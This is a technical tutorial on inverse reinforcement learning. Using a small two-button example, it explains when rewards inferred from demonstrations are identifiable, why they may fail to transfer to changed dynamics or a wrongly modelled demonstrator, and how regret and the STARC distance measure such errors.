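# Identifiability of learned rewards under changed dynamics and wrong models of the demonstrator

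## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to whatever happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Engineers use this approach when good behaviour is easy to demonstrate but hard to capture in a formula. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a well-known early case in which a remote-controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone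 watching an optimal controller can recover the cost function behind it.

### States, actions and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts in steps. In state s the agent picks an action a, and the dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′. A starting distribution gives the probability of each initial state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Everything in this model except the reward function makes up the environment.

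A policy π(a | s) is the probability of each action in each state. The agent cares about the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value of a state is the sum the agent can expect from there if it follows π, and the action-value is what it can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π ]

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ]

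Here E stands for the average over everything random. The best attainable versions carry a star:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ], where V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

For example, a small environment has four states, Start, A, B and End, and two buttons. In Start, button 1 leads to A and button 2 leads to B. Either button leads from A or B to End, which is absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves it. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in every other state, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of A is therefore 1 and the value of B is 0. The agent reaches A one step after pressing button 1 in Start, so Q*(Start, button 1) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and Q*(Start, button 2) = 0.

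Many authors let the reward depend only on the state and action. This loses nothing when the dynamics are fixed, since R(s, a, s′) can be replaced by its average over the possible next states. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the averaged reward is equivalent to the original only under the dynamics used for the averaging. A reward meant for an environment with different dynamics therefore has to keep the next state as an argument.

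### Why infer a reward instead of copying the policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form, which is to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The observer knows the states and actions, and usually the dynamics and the discount factor too. If every state keeps recurring, the observer can also learn the policy from a long enough record by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Cao and colleagues use this to separate the statistical task of estimating the policy from the inverse problem of inferring the reward from the policy. Any ambiguity in the inverse problem remains however much data the observer collects.

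A learner meant only to behave like the demonstrator could copy the policy and skip the second step. Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward function because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Suppose the wires behind the two buttons are swapped, so that button 1 now leads to B and button 2 to A. A learner that copied an optimal demonstrator still presses button 1 and earns nothing. A learner that has learned that A gives a reward of 1 can work out the new best action and earns 0.9.

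Real changes are usually less drastic than crossed wires, but Arora and Doshi, following an earlier argument of Russell's, note that even a change in how noisy the dynamics are can make a learned policy unusable and hard to repair. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes a common case, in which a robot's demonstrations come from a simulator but the robot has to work in the real world. The Lucas critique of 1976 describes a similar problem in economics. People adjust their decision rules when the government changes its policy, so a model fitted to their old decisions will mispredict the new ones.

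*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) still opens with the contrast between a cloned policy, which is tied to its training dynamics, and a reward, which can "in principle" transfer to unseen ones. The qualification matters because the argument is sound for the demonstrator's true reward, whereas a learner has only a reward it reconstructed from behaviour in one environment. Skalse and Abate add that how much this matters depends on how the reward is used. An inferred reward has to match the demonstrator's real intentions if the aim is to find out what someone wants, but not if the aim is imitation and the reward helps with that.

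### Three models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. This assumption is called the demonstrator model, and most work in the field uses one of three.

Ng and Russell took the demonstrator to be optimal, so that it only ever takes actions with the highest action-value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = V*(s)

In the two-button environment, this demonstrator presses button 1 every time. The observer learns that A is at least as good as B, but not how much better it is, if at all. This conclusion is weak because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. If the demonstrator presses button 2 even once by mistake, no reward that prefers A can account for the data under this model.

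A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often. It picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its optimal action-value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q*(s, b)/T), with the sum running over all actions b

The temperature T sets how noisy the choice is. Ramachandran and Amir used this rule in their Bayesian version of the problem in 2007.

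A soft-optimal demonstrator, which goes back to Ziebart's work on maximum causal entropy, has a different objective. At every step it collects the reward plus T times the entropy of its own choice. Entropy measures randomness: it is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and log 2, about 0.69, when the agent tosses a coin between two. The resulting policy has the same exponential form with different values inside:

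Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV_soft(s′) ]

V_soft(s) = T log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, b)/T)

π(a | s) = exp( (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))/T )

Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy bonus lets an algorithm treat a poor action as a random mistake. Every set of demonstrations therefore has some probability under the model, which is useful when the demonstrators are human. As the temperature T goes to 0, the soft-optimal policy approaches an optimal one.

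With T = 1, the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators both press button 1 in Start with probability exp(0.9)/(exp(0.9) + 1), or about 0.71. They agree here because the two buttons have the same effect as each other in A, and likewise in B, so the demonstrator can press at random in either place and the entropy bonuses cancel.

The two demonstrators behave differently once a later mistake is penalised. Suppose that in A, button 1 still gives a reward of 1 but button 2 now gives −10. The optimal value of A is still 1, since an optimal agent never presses the wrong button, so the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still chooses A with probability 0.71. The soft-optimal demonstrator has to press button 1 in A practically every time, which leaves it almost no entropy bonus. In B it can still choose between the buttons at random and get a bonus of 0.69. The advantage of A therefore falls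 from 1 to 0.31, and after discounting, the probability that this demonstrator chooses A in Start falls to 0.57. Skalse and Abate give an everyday example with two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. A person who knows that they are liable to slip may take the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this kind of caution. Boltzmann rationality does not capture it, because its noise enters each choice separately and the values behind the choice assume perfect play from then on.

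How much this matters in practice varies. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) compares the two policies on an open grid where each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches a goal. The values are far apart in absolute terms because the entropy bonus is much larger than the step penalties, but the differences between actions are similar, and both policies give sensible paths to the goal. The open grid is a mild test, though, because mistakes do little harm almost anywhere on it.

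In both noisy models, multiplying the reward and the temperature T by the same positive number leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, so behaviour alone can't determine the scale of the reward. If the reward for being in A is 2 and T is also 2, the demonstrator presses button 1 with probability 0.71, as before. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of setting T to 1 and measuring all rewards in those units. Dynamic discrete choice models are economists' models of people who make a series of choices. They use the same exponential rule, but they assume that the agent makes no mistakes and responds optimally to random shocks to its payoffs that the observer can't see.

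### Fitting a reward to the data

Gleave and Toyer describe the standard procedure for the soft-optimal model. It starts with a guess at the reward, written as a weighted sum of features of the situation, and computes the soft-optimal policy for that guess. It then compares the discounted counts of each feature under this policy and in the demonstrations, and raises the weights of features with higher counts in the demonstrations. These steps repeat until the counts match. For a reward of this form, the procedure moves the weights in the same direction as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations.

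In the two-button environment without the trap, suppose the only feature is "being in A", with weight θ. At θ = 0, the computed policy presses each button half the time, so its discounted count for A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The demonstrator's count is higher, at 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64, so θ rises until the two counts match at θ = 1, the true weight.

That success depends largely on using a single feature. With a second feature, "pressing button 1 in Start", whose weight is w, the log-odds of button 1 (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of button 2) become 0.9θ + w. The demonstrations show only that this sum is 0.9. The true reward, with θ = 1 and w = 0, fits them, but so does a reward with θ = 0 and w = 0.9, which puts no value on A and rewards the button press itself. Every other combination of weights on the line 0.9θ + w = 0.9 fits equally well.

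### Fit, transfer and the wrong model

Three separate things can now go wrong, and it is easy to run them together.

One question is which rewards produce the observed behaviour, given unlimited data and a correct demonstrator model. Lazzati and Metelli call these rewards the feasible set. The line above is part of one such set, and moving along it is a case of potential shaping, which rewards the agent earlier or later for the same progress. The data identify the reward if the feasible set contains only one, up to some harmless change, and otherwise identify it only partially.

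The rewards in that set may not transfer to other dynamics. With the original wiring, no number of demonstrations could distinguish the reward for being in A from the reward for pressing button 1. When the wires are crossed, the log-odds of pressing button 1 become w − 0.9θ. Under the reward for being in A, they are −0.9, so the agent mostly presses button 2 and reaches A. Under the reward for the button press, they are +0.9, so the agent mostly presses button 1 and ends up in B.

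Misspecification is a fault in the demonstrator model. If the reward for button 1 in A is lowered from 1 to 0.5 in the environment with the trap, a soft-optimal demonstrator presses button 1 in Start only 46% of the time, because it values the coin toss available in B at more than 0.5. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that B is worth about 0.19 more than A, when A is actually worth 0.5 more. The observer ranks the two states in the wrong order despite having unlimited data and a model whose formula looks almost the same as the right one. Human demonstrators have biases, so their behaviour presumably differs from either formula by more than the two formulas differ from each other.

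### Regret as the measure of failure

The distance between a learned reward and the true one is a poor measure of whether the learned reward works. A reward of 100 for being in A is far from a reward of 1, but an agent that maximises either does the same thing. Counting the states in which the learned policy and the right policy disagree is also a poor measure. Arora and Doshi object that a single state may decide the whole task. In the two-button environment without the trap, a policy that differs from the right one in A, B and End disagrees in three of the four states but loses no reward, while a policy that differs only in Start loses all of it.

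Their conclusion is to compare what the policies earn. Regret, also called suboptimality, is the true reward that the agent gives up by optimising the learned reward:

regret = V*(start) − V^π̂(start)

Here π̂ is the optimal policy for the learned reward in the target environment, where the agent will use it. Both values are calculated using the true reward in that environment. For the learned reward for pressing the button, regret is 0 with the original wiring and 0.9 with the wires crossed. Lazzati and Metelli use the loss in one given target environment. Villin and colleagues use the worst case over a set of dynamics, which is 0.9 for these two wirings.

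Villin and colleagues also include the entropy bonus in the values, which changes which errors count as harmless. An agent that plans with a reward of 100 for being in A, and with the bonus at temperature 1, presses button 1 practically always. It loses nothing when the bonus is left out of the values, but about 0.34 when it is included, because the best policy for the true reward keeps some randomness and collects the bonus for it. A claim that regret is small is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the values include the bonus.

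Either way, computing regret requires knowing the true reward. Researchers can measure regret in experiments where they chose the demonstrator's reward. For a human demonstrator, they have to rely on theorems that bound regret, and those theorems assume a model of the demonstrator.

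## Which reward functions produce the same behaviour

A demonstrator model maps each reward function to a policy, and it can map many reward functions to the same policy. Skalse and Abate base their definition of identification on this. For a fixed environment and demonstrator model, two reward functions belong to the same group if the model maps them to the same policy. These groups partition the set of all reward functions, and the group that maps to the observed policy is that policy's feasible set.

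Which rewards belong to the same group depends on the environment and the demonstrator model but not on the learning algorithm. If all the rewards in a group have the same optimal policies in a given environment, someone who only wants an optimal policy for that environment can use any of them.

### Potential shaping

One way to change a reward without changing behaviour comes from work on a different problem. Programmers often add bonuses to a reward to help an agent learn faster, and the agent may then chase the bonuses instead of doing the task. A bonus for every step towards a goal, for example, with no charge for steps away from it, can make walking back and forth more profitable than arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential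 Φ(s), which is any number the programmer likes for each state, and adds only differences in potential:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of a state on the way in and loses it again on the way out. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the additions have the discounted sum

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, and the term left at the end of the path tends to zero because γ is below 1. The total therefore depends only on the starting state. The value of every policy from state s falls by Φ(s), and so does the action-value of every action in s. All three demonstrator models depend only on differences between the action-values in a state, so the demonstrator's behaviour does not change.

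In the two-button environment, if A has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the reward for the step from Start to A and subtracts 1 from the reward for the step out of A. The true reward of 1 for being in A then becomes a reward of 0.9 for reaching A and 0 for being there. Adding a constant to every reward is also potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −10.

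Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) show why a programmer might want this. An agent that balances a pole on a cart, and loses reward only when it crashes, can't at first tell a tilting pole from an upright one. A potential that falls as the pole tilts penalises the tilt before the crash, without changing the best policy. The slides recommend a potential close to the optimal value V*. With Φ equal to V* in the two-button environment (0.9 in Start, 1 in A and 0 elsewhere), pressing button 2 in Start gives a reward of −0.9 and every other action gives 0. The immediate reward now reflects all the consequences of the choice, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts optimally.

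Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, which gives a programmer more freedom in designing a reward but makes it harder for an observer to infer one. For example, an agent rewarded for being in A behaves just like one that gets no reward for being in A but is penalised for pressing button 2.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour whatever the dynamics. If the observer knows the dynamics, however, there are other changes that leave behaviour the same in that particular environment.

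### Successor redistribution and scaling

When an action can lead to several next states, the agent cares about the average reward over them. Successor redistribution moves reward among those next states and keeps the average the same:

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) ] = E[ R₁(s, a, s′) ] for every state s and action a

Suppose button 1 leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. A reward of 1 for the step to A and 0 for the step to B averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0.5 for the step to A and 2 for the step to B. The two reward functions rank the outcomes in opposite order, but no one can distinguish them from demonstrations, because the demonstrator chooses the button and not the outcome. Transitions with probability zero do not affect the average, so their rewards can take any value.

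The freedom to assign any reward to impossible transitions matters even in the original two-button environment, where the buttons are reliable. Potential shaping turned the true reward into 0.9 for the step from Start to A, whichever button causes it. A reward of 0.9 for pressing button 1 differs from this because it also rewards pressing button 1 and arriving in B, and gives nothing for pressing button 2 and arriving in A. Successor redistribution allows the change because neither transition happens with the original wiring, but both can happen if someone crosses the wires.

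Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a number c above zero:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c R₁(s, a, s′)

An optimal demonstrator behaves the same way for any c, but a noisy demonstrator's behaviour changes with c if the temperature T is fixed. In the two-button environment, doubling the reward raises the probability that the noisy demonstrator presses button 1 in Start from 0.71 to 0.86.

### What an optimal demonstrator reveals

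*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest version the reward R depends only on the current state, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Number the actions so that the demonstrator's choice is action 1 everywhere, and write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under that action and Pₐ for the matrix under another action a. The value of the demonstrator's policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, the immediate reward drops out of the comparison between actions because it is the same for all of them. The policy is optimal exactly when action 1 leads to next states that are worth at least as much on average, or P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives

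(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

In the two-button environment, most of these inequalities reduce to 0 ≥ 0 because the buttons do the same thing everywhere except in Start. The remaining one is R(A) + 0.9V(End) ≥ R(B) + 0.9V(End), which simplifies to R(A) ≥ R(B). The rewards in Start and End can be anything.

A reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the demonstrator would have done, and 0 otherwise, fits the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, as does the all-zero reward. Ng and Russell used linear programming to choose a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule avoids the useless solutions, but it reflects the observer's preference and adds no evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

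Later work kept the whole set instead of choosing from it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) finds the idea of the feasible reward set already implicit in Ng and Russell and credits Metelli and co-authors with the first analysis, in 2021, of how much data it takes to estimate one in an environment the learner has to explore. The paper also describes a way to write down every member of the set using values and advantages. The advantage A(s, a) of an action is its action-value minus the value of the state, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for a worse one. Rearranging the definition of the action-value gives

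R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[ V(s′) ] + A(s, a)

Any choice of V gives a feasible reward, provided that A is 0 for the actions the demonstrator takes and 0 or less for the rest. The V term is potential shaping again, with V as the negative of the potential. The A term adds further freedom because an optimal demonstrator makes no mistakes, so the demonstrations don't show how much return a mistake would lose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach to suboptimal demonstrators.

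Skalse and Abate tighten the condition by assuming that the demonstrator uses all optimal actions and no others. A reward then fits only if A is strictly negative for every action the demonstrator avoids, and the all-zero reward fits only a demonstrator who uses every action in every state. They use the term "optimality-preserving transformations" for the reward changes that this condition still allows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) had already characterised all the changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task. That set is larger than the one Ng, Harada and Russell found, which contains only changes that preserve optimal policies in every task.

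Even under this generous assumption, an optimal demonstrator's behaviour leaves much of the reward undetermined. In the version of the example with a trap, button 1 in A gives 1 and button 2 in A gives −10, so an optimal demonstrator goes to A and presses button 1. It would do the same if button 2 gave 0.5. But the two rewards rank the bad policies differently. Going to B has a value of 0 from Start under both rewards. This is far better than going to A and pressing button 2 when that button gives −10, since the value from Start is then −9, but worse when the button gives 0.5 and the value is 0.45. The difference matters to an agent that can't carry out the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that pairs of rewards with the same best policy but different rankings of the others exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

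### What a soft-optimal demonstrator reveals

A demonstrator who makes mistakes at a rate that depends on their cost reveals more. Taking the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + V_soft(s) − γE[ V_soft(s′) ]

The observer knows everything on the right side of the formula except V_soft, and the central theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that the observed policy π does not determine it. For any choice of a number v(s) for each state, replacing V_soft with v in the formula gives a reward whose soft-optimal policy is π and whose soft value is v. The only requirement is that π gives every action positive probability.

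The proof begins by checking that v is consistent with the new reward. If the next states have value v, the action-value is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[ v(s′) ] = T log π(a | s) + v(s)

and the soft value of the state is

T log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T) = v(s) + T log Σ π(a | s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. The policy that goes with these values is exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/T), which is π(a | s).

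The last step is to show that v is the new reward's only soft value. Let g(s) be the difference between the actual soft value and v(s), divided by T. Cao and colleagues show that in the state where g is smallest, it is at least γ times an average of g over next states, and hence at least γ times its own smallest value. Since γ is below 1, the smallest value can't be negative. A similar argument shows that the largest value can't be positive, so g is zero everywhere.

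In the two-button environment with T = 1, the true soft values are 7.48 in Start, 7.93 in A and 6.93 in both B and End. They are large because the agent keeps receiving 0.69 at every step in End for choosing between the buttons at random. Putting these values into the formula returns the true reward. For pressing button 1 in Start, it gives log 0.71 + 7.48 − 0.9 × 7.93 = 0, and for either button in A it gives log 0.5 + 7.93 − 0.9 × 6.93 = 1.

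If v(A) alone is lowered by 1, to 6.93, the reward for pressing button 1 in Start becomes 0.9 and the reward in A becomes 0. Button 2 in Start still gives 0, as do B and End. This is the earlier reward for the button press, which belongs to a much larger family of reward functions.

With n states and k actions, a reward on state-action pairs has nk unknowns. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Observing it therefore leaves n unknowns undetermined, the value v(s) for each state. The two-button environment has eight unknowns and four observed probabilities, so four unknowns remain. One of these only adds a constant to every reward, but the other three change how rewards compare across states and actions.

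By the same count, an optimal demonstrator leaves more of the reward undetermined. If the demonstrator takes one action in each state, the n values of V and the n(k − 1) advantages of the unused actions are all free, as long as no advantage is positive. That gives nk free values, the same as the number of unknowns. The demonstrations rule out some rewards, but the set that remains has the same dimension as the full space of rewards.

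Restricting the form of the reward does not necessarily make it identifiable. Cao and colleagues give an example with real-valued states and actions, linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, and a quadratic reward with six coefficients. The soft-optimal policy is Gaussian, with a mean that is linear in the state. An observer can learn only the slope and offset of the mean and the spread of the policy, which leaves three of the six coefficients free.

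The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives R(s, a) = T log π(a | s). This reward contains no goals and no information about the dynamics, since it is just higher for actions that the demonstrator takes more often. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a myopic reward. They prove that if the candidate rewards are exactly the logarithms of a set of candidate policies, one standard form of inverse reinforcement learning becomes the same optimisation problem as behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the data. A learner can therefore output a reward function that fits perfectly without having learned anything beyond the policy.

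### Boltzmann rationality and rewards on the next state

Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity has the same form for Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators, although the two behave differently. For either demonstrator, two rewards give the same policy when T is known if and only if potential shaping and successor redistribution turn one into the other.

The reason is easy to see in the Boltzmann case. The log-probabilities of two actions differ by the difference in their optimal action-values, divided by T. Comparing each action with the most probable one therefore gives its advantage:

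A*(s, a) = T log π(a | s) − T log π(best action | s)

In Start, this gives log(0.29/0.71) = −0.9 for button 2, which is the true loss from pressing it. The observer therefore has the advantages, which an optimal demonstrator's behaviour would not reveal, and the equation R = V − γE[V] + A leaves only the value of each state undetermined.

Although the ambiguity has the same form in the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, a given policy generally corresponds to a different set of rewards under each, so the models aren't interchangeable.

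Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and action. This averages over next states and so removes successor redistribution, which is why it does not appear in their theorem. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the two-button environment has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 unknowns, and the policy still determines only four. Of the remaining 28, four are potentials and 24 come from successor redistribution, three for each of the eight state-action pairs. These 24 all concern transitions that never occur in the source environment, such as a jump from Start straight to End, so they matter only if the dynamics change.

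### Continuous states and weighted features

The theorems so far assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes most robots. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the soft-optimal result to general spaces, including continuous positions and steering angles, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The reward and the potential may change from step to step, and the potential after the last step is zero. Two rewards lead to the same distribution over paths if and only if their difference is potential shaping, apart from changes in situations that occur with probability zero. These situations are the same for every reward, because every soft-optimal policy spreads some probability over all available actions.

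One direction of the proof uses the telescoping argument again. Shaping adds the same constant to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. For the other direction, suppose two rewards give the same policy. The log-probabilities then cancel when we subtract one reward's equation from the other's, so the difference between the rewards is a shaping term whose potential is the difference between their soft values.

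They also give a practical test for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Some changes in the weights alter the reward only by potential shaping, up to those events of probability zero. The fitting loss is flat in exactly these directions, so no amount of data can determine the weights along them. The flat directions are the same for all weights, so an engineer can find them at an initial guess, before knowing anything about the true reward. In the example with one weight for being in A and another for pressing button 1 in Start, raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 0.9 is such a direction.

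### Why the ambiguity is harmless in the source environment

Potential shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. Successor redistribution doesn't change the expected return of any policy. So a learner with unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal demonstrator, and the right model of that demonstrator, learns a reward that ranks all policies in the source environment as the true reward does. Skalse and Abate also prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way only if some combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

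The table compares four rewards that produce the same behaviour in the two-button environment when the demonstrator is soft-optimal with T = 1. The last column gives the return from Start, excluding entropy bonuses, of a policy that presses button 1 at Start with probability p.

| Reward | Button 1 in Start | Button 2 in Start | In A | In B and End | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9p |
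| Reward for the button press | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9p |
| True reward shaped with V* | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9p − 0.9 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.9p − 7.48 |

All four returns rise with p at the same rate, so pressing button 1 every time is optimal under each reward, and regret is zero. The four rewards still share an optimal policy when the entropy bonus is added to the returns, because the bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward.

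The guarantee is weaker for an optimal demonstrator. If the demonstrations include every optimal action, all the rewards that fit have the same optimal policies, and planning with any of them is safe. If the demonstrator sometimes leaves out an optimal action, the observer can't assume that a missing action is worse, and Skalse and Abate show that the data no longer determine even the set of optimal policies. The all-zero reward then fits the data again. An agent planning with it has no reason to avoid button 2, and its regret can be as high as 0.9.

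Planning can improve on the demonstrations when the demonstrator is noisy. An agent that copies the soft-optimal demonstrator presses button 1 with probability 0.71 and earns 0.64 on average. An agent that uses the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy as its reward, and maximises it without an entropy bonus, presses button 1 every time and earns 0.9.

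## Why equal behaviour in one environment does not carry over to another

The reward for the button press fits the demonstrations exactly, but when the wires are crossed it leads the agent to B, where the agent earns 0 instead of 0.9. More data or a better demonstrator model would not have helped, because whether the two rewards are equivalent depends on the dynamics.

### Three standards of equivalence

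Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Both standards depend on the policies' returns, and a policy's return depends on where its actions lead. Two rewards can therefore meet either standard under one set of dynamics and fail it under another.

Skalse and Abate define a stricter standard that does not depend on the dynamics. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of states and actions, whether or not the environment allows it, and a reward function gives each trajectory a discounted return. Two rewards meet the standard if, for every starting state, they rank all probability distributions over trajectories in the same order. A policy and a set of dynamics produce one such distribution, so two rewards that meet the standard also rank all policies in the same order under any dynamics.

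The two rewards in the button example fail this test because they differ on trajectories that can't occur with the original wiring, such as pressing button 1 and arriving in B.

Two rewards meet the stricter standard if and only if potential shaping and positive scaling turn one into the other. Successor redistribution is no longer allowed. The proof compares each trajectory with a lottery between the trajectories from the same state that have the highest and lowest returns under the first reward. Suppose a trajectory's return is 30% of the way from the lowest to the highest. A lottery with a 30% chance of the best trajectory and a 70% chance of the worst then has the same expected return. The second reward must also rank the two as equal, so the trajectory's return is 30% of the way up under that reward too. The second reward's returns are therefore a positive multiple of the first's, plus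 a constant for each starting state. Scaling gives the multiple, and shaping gives the constants because it lowers every return from state s by Φ(s).

Transfer does not quite require two rewards to be the same up to shaping and scaling. Suppose one reward gives 1 for pressing button 1 in Start and arriving in A, 0.5 for pressing it and arriving in B, and 0 otherwise. A second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.5. Shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other, but they rank policies the same way under every dynamics. Under any given dynamics, a policy's return for either reward is the discounted number of times it presses button 1 in Start, multiplied by an average reward that is the same for all policies and never negative. Skalse and Abate use such a pair to show that ranking policies the same way under every dynamics is a weaker condition than their strict one.

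| Standard | Changes it permits | Where it protects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same optimal policies | Any that preserve the optimal actions | One environment, if the agent plans perfectly |
| Same ranking of all policies | Shaping, successor redistribution, scaling | One environment |
| Same ranking of all distributions over trajectories | Shaping, scaling | Any dynamics with the same discount factor |

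### The STARC distance

These standards are pass-or-fail, but a learned reward that is slightly wrong in the target environment might still be good enough. Measuring how wrong it is requires a better distance than plain subtraction, which can make opposite rewards look alike. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for being in A differ by only 0.02 but lead to opposite behaviour.

*STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", proposes a better measure that removes harmless differences between rewards before comparing them. The calculation applies to one environment and has three steps.

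The first step removes shaping and successor redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy π as a reference and replace the reward with

C(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s) ]

which is the advantage of each action over the reference policy. Averaging over s′ removes successor redistribution, and shaping drops out because it lowers the value of a state and of every action in it by the same amount.

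The second step removes the scale by dividing C by its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If all policies are equally good under a reward, its C is zero everywhere and is left at zero. The last step takes half the straight-line distance between the two results. This value ranges from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in exactly opposite order.

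Suppose the reference policy in the two-button environment presses button 2 everywhere. With the original wiring, both the true reward and the reward for the button press give C = 0.9 for button 1 in Start and 0 for everything else, so their distance is 0. With the wires crossed, the reference policy reaches A, and pressing button 1 in Start has an advantage of −0.9 under the true reward and +0.9 under the reward for the button press. Dividing each by its size gives −1 and +1, so the two rewards are opposite and their distance is 1.

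Distances in between are harder to interpret without a link to regret. Skalse and Abate supply one, using a demanding notion of regret. They consider every pair of policies in which the learned reward ranks the second at least as high as the first, and ask how much true reward an agent could lose by switching from the first to the second. The largest such loss, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst true returns, satisfies

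L × distance ≤ largest loss / gap ≤ U × distance

for positive constants L and U that depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

For example, in the original wiring, suppose the learned reward matches the true one except that it adds 1 for pressing button 1 in A. Its distance from the true reward is 0.41. An agent that optimises either reward goes to A, so ordinary regret is 0. But under the learned reward, always reaching A and pressing button 2 there has the same return as reaching A half the time and pressing button 1. Switching from the first policy to the second loses 0.45 of true reward, half the gap of 0.9. An agent that plans perfectly would never make this switch, but one that only looks for improvements on its current policy might.

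The upper bound follows from a short chain of inequalities. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's return under the standardised true and learned rewards, and suppose they never differ by more than u. If the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) ≤ J₂(π₁) + u ≤ J₂(π₂) + u ≤ J₁(π₂) + 2u

so the switch costs at most 2u. In turn, u is at most the largest difference between the rewards on any one transition, divided by 1 − γ, because that difference can recur at every step. With γ = 0.9, the switch costs at most 20 times that difference. Undoing the standardisation multiplies the loss by the size of the true reward, and this size is at most a constant times the gap between the best and worst returns.

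The lower bound has a geometric explanation. We can describe each policy by how often it uses each transition, with discounting. The return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward function is a direction across the set of policies. The STARC distance between two reward functions grows with the angle between their directions. Unless that angle is zero, the agent can switch from one policy to another in a way that raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other, and a wider angle allows a bigger loss.

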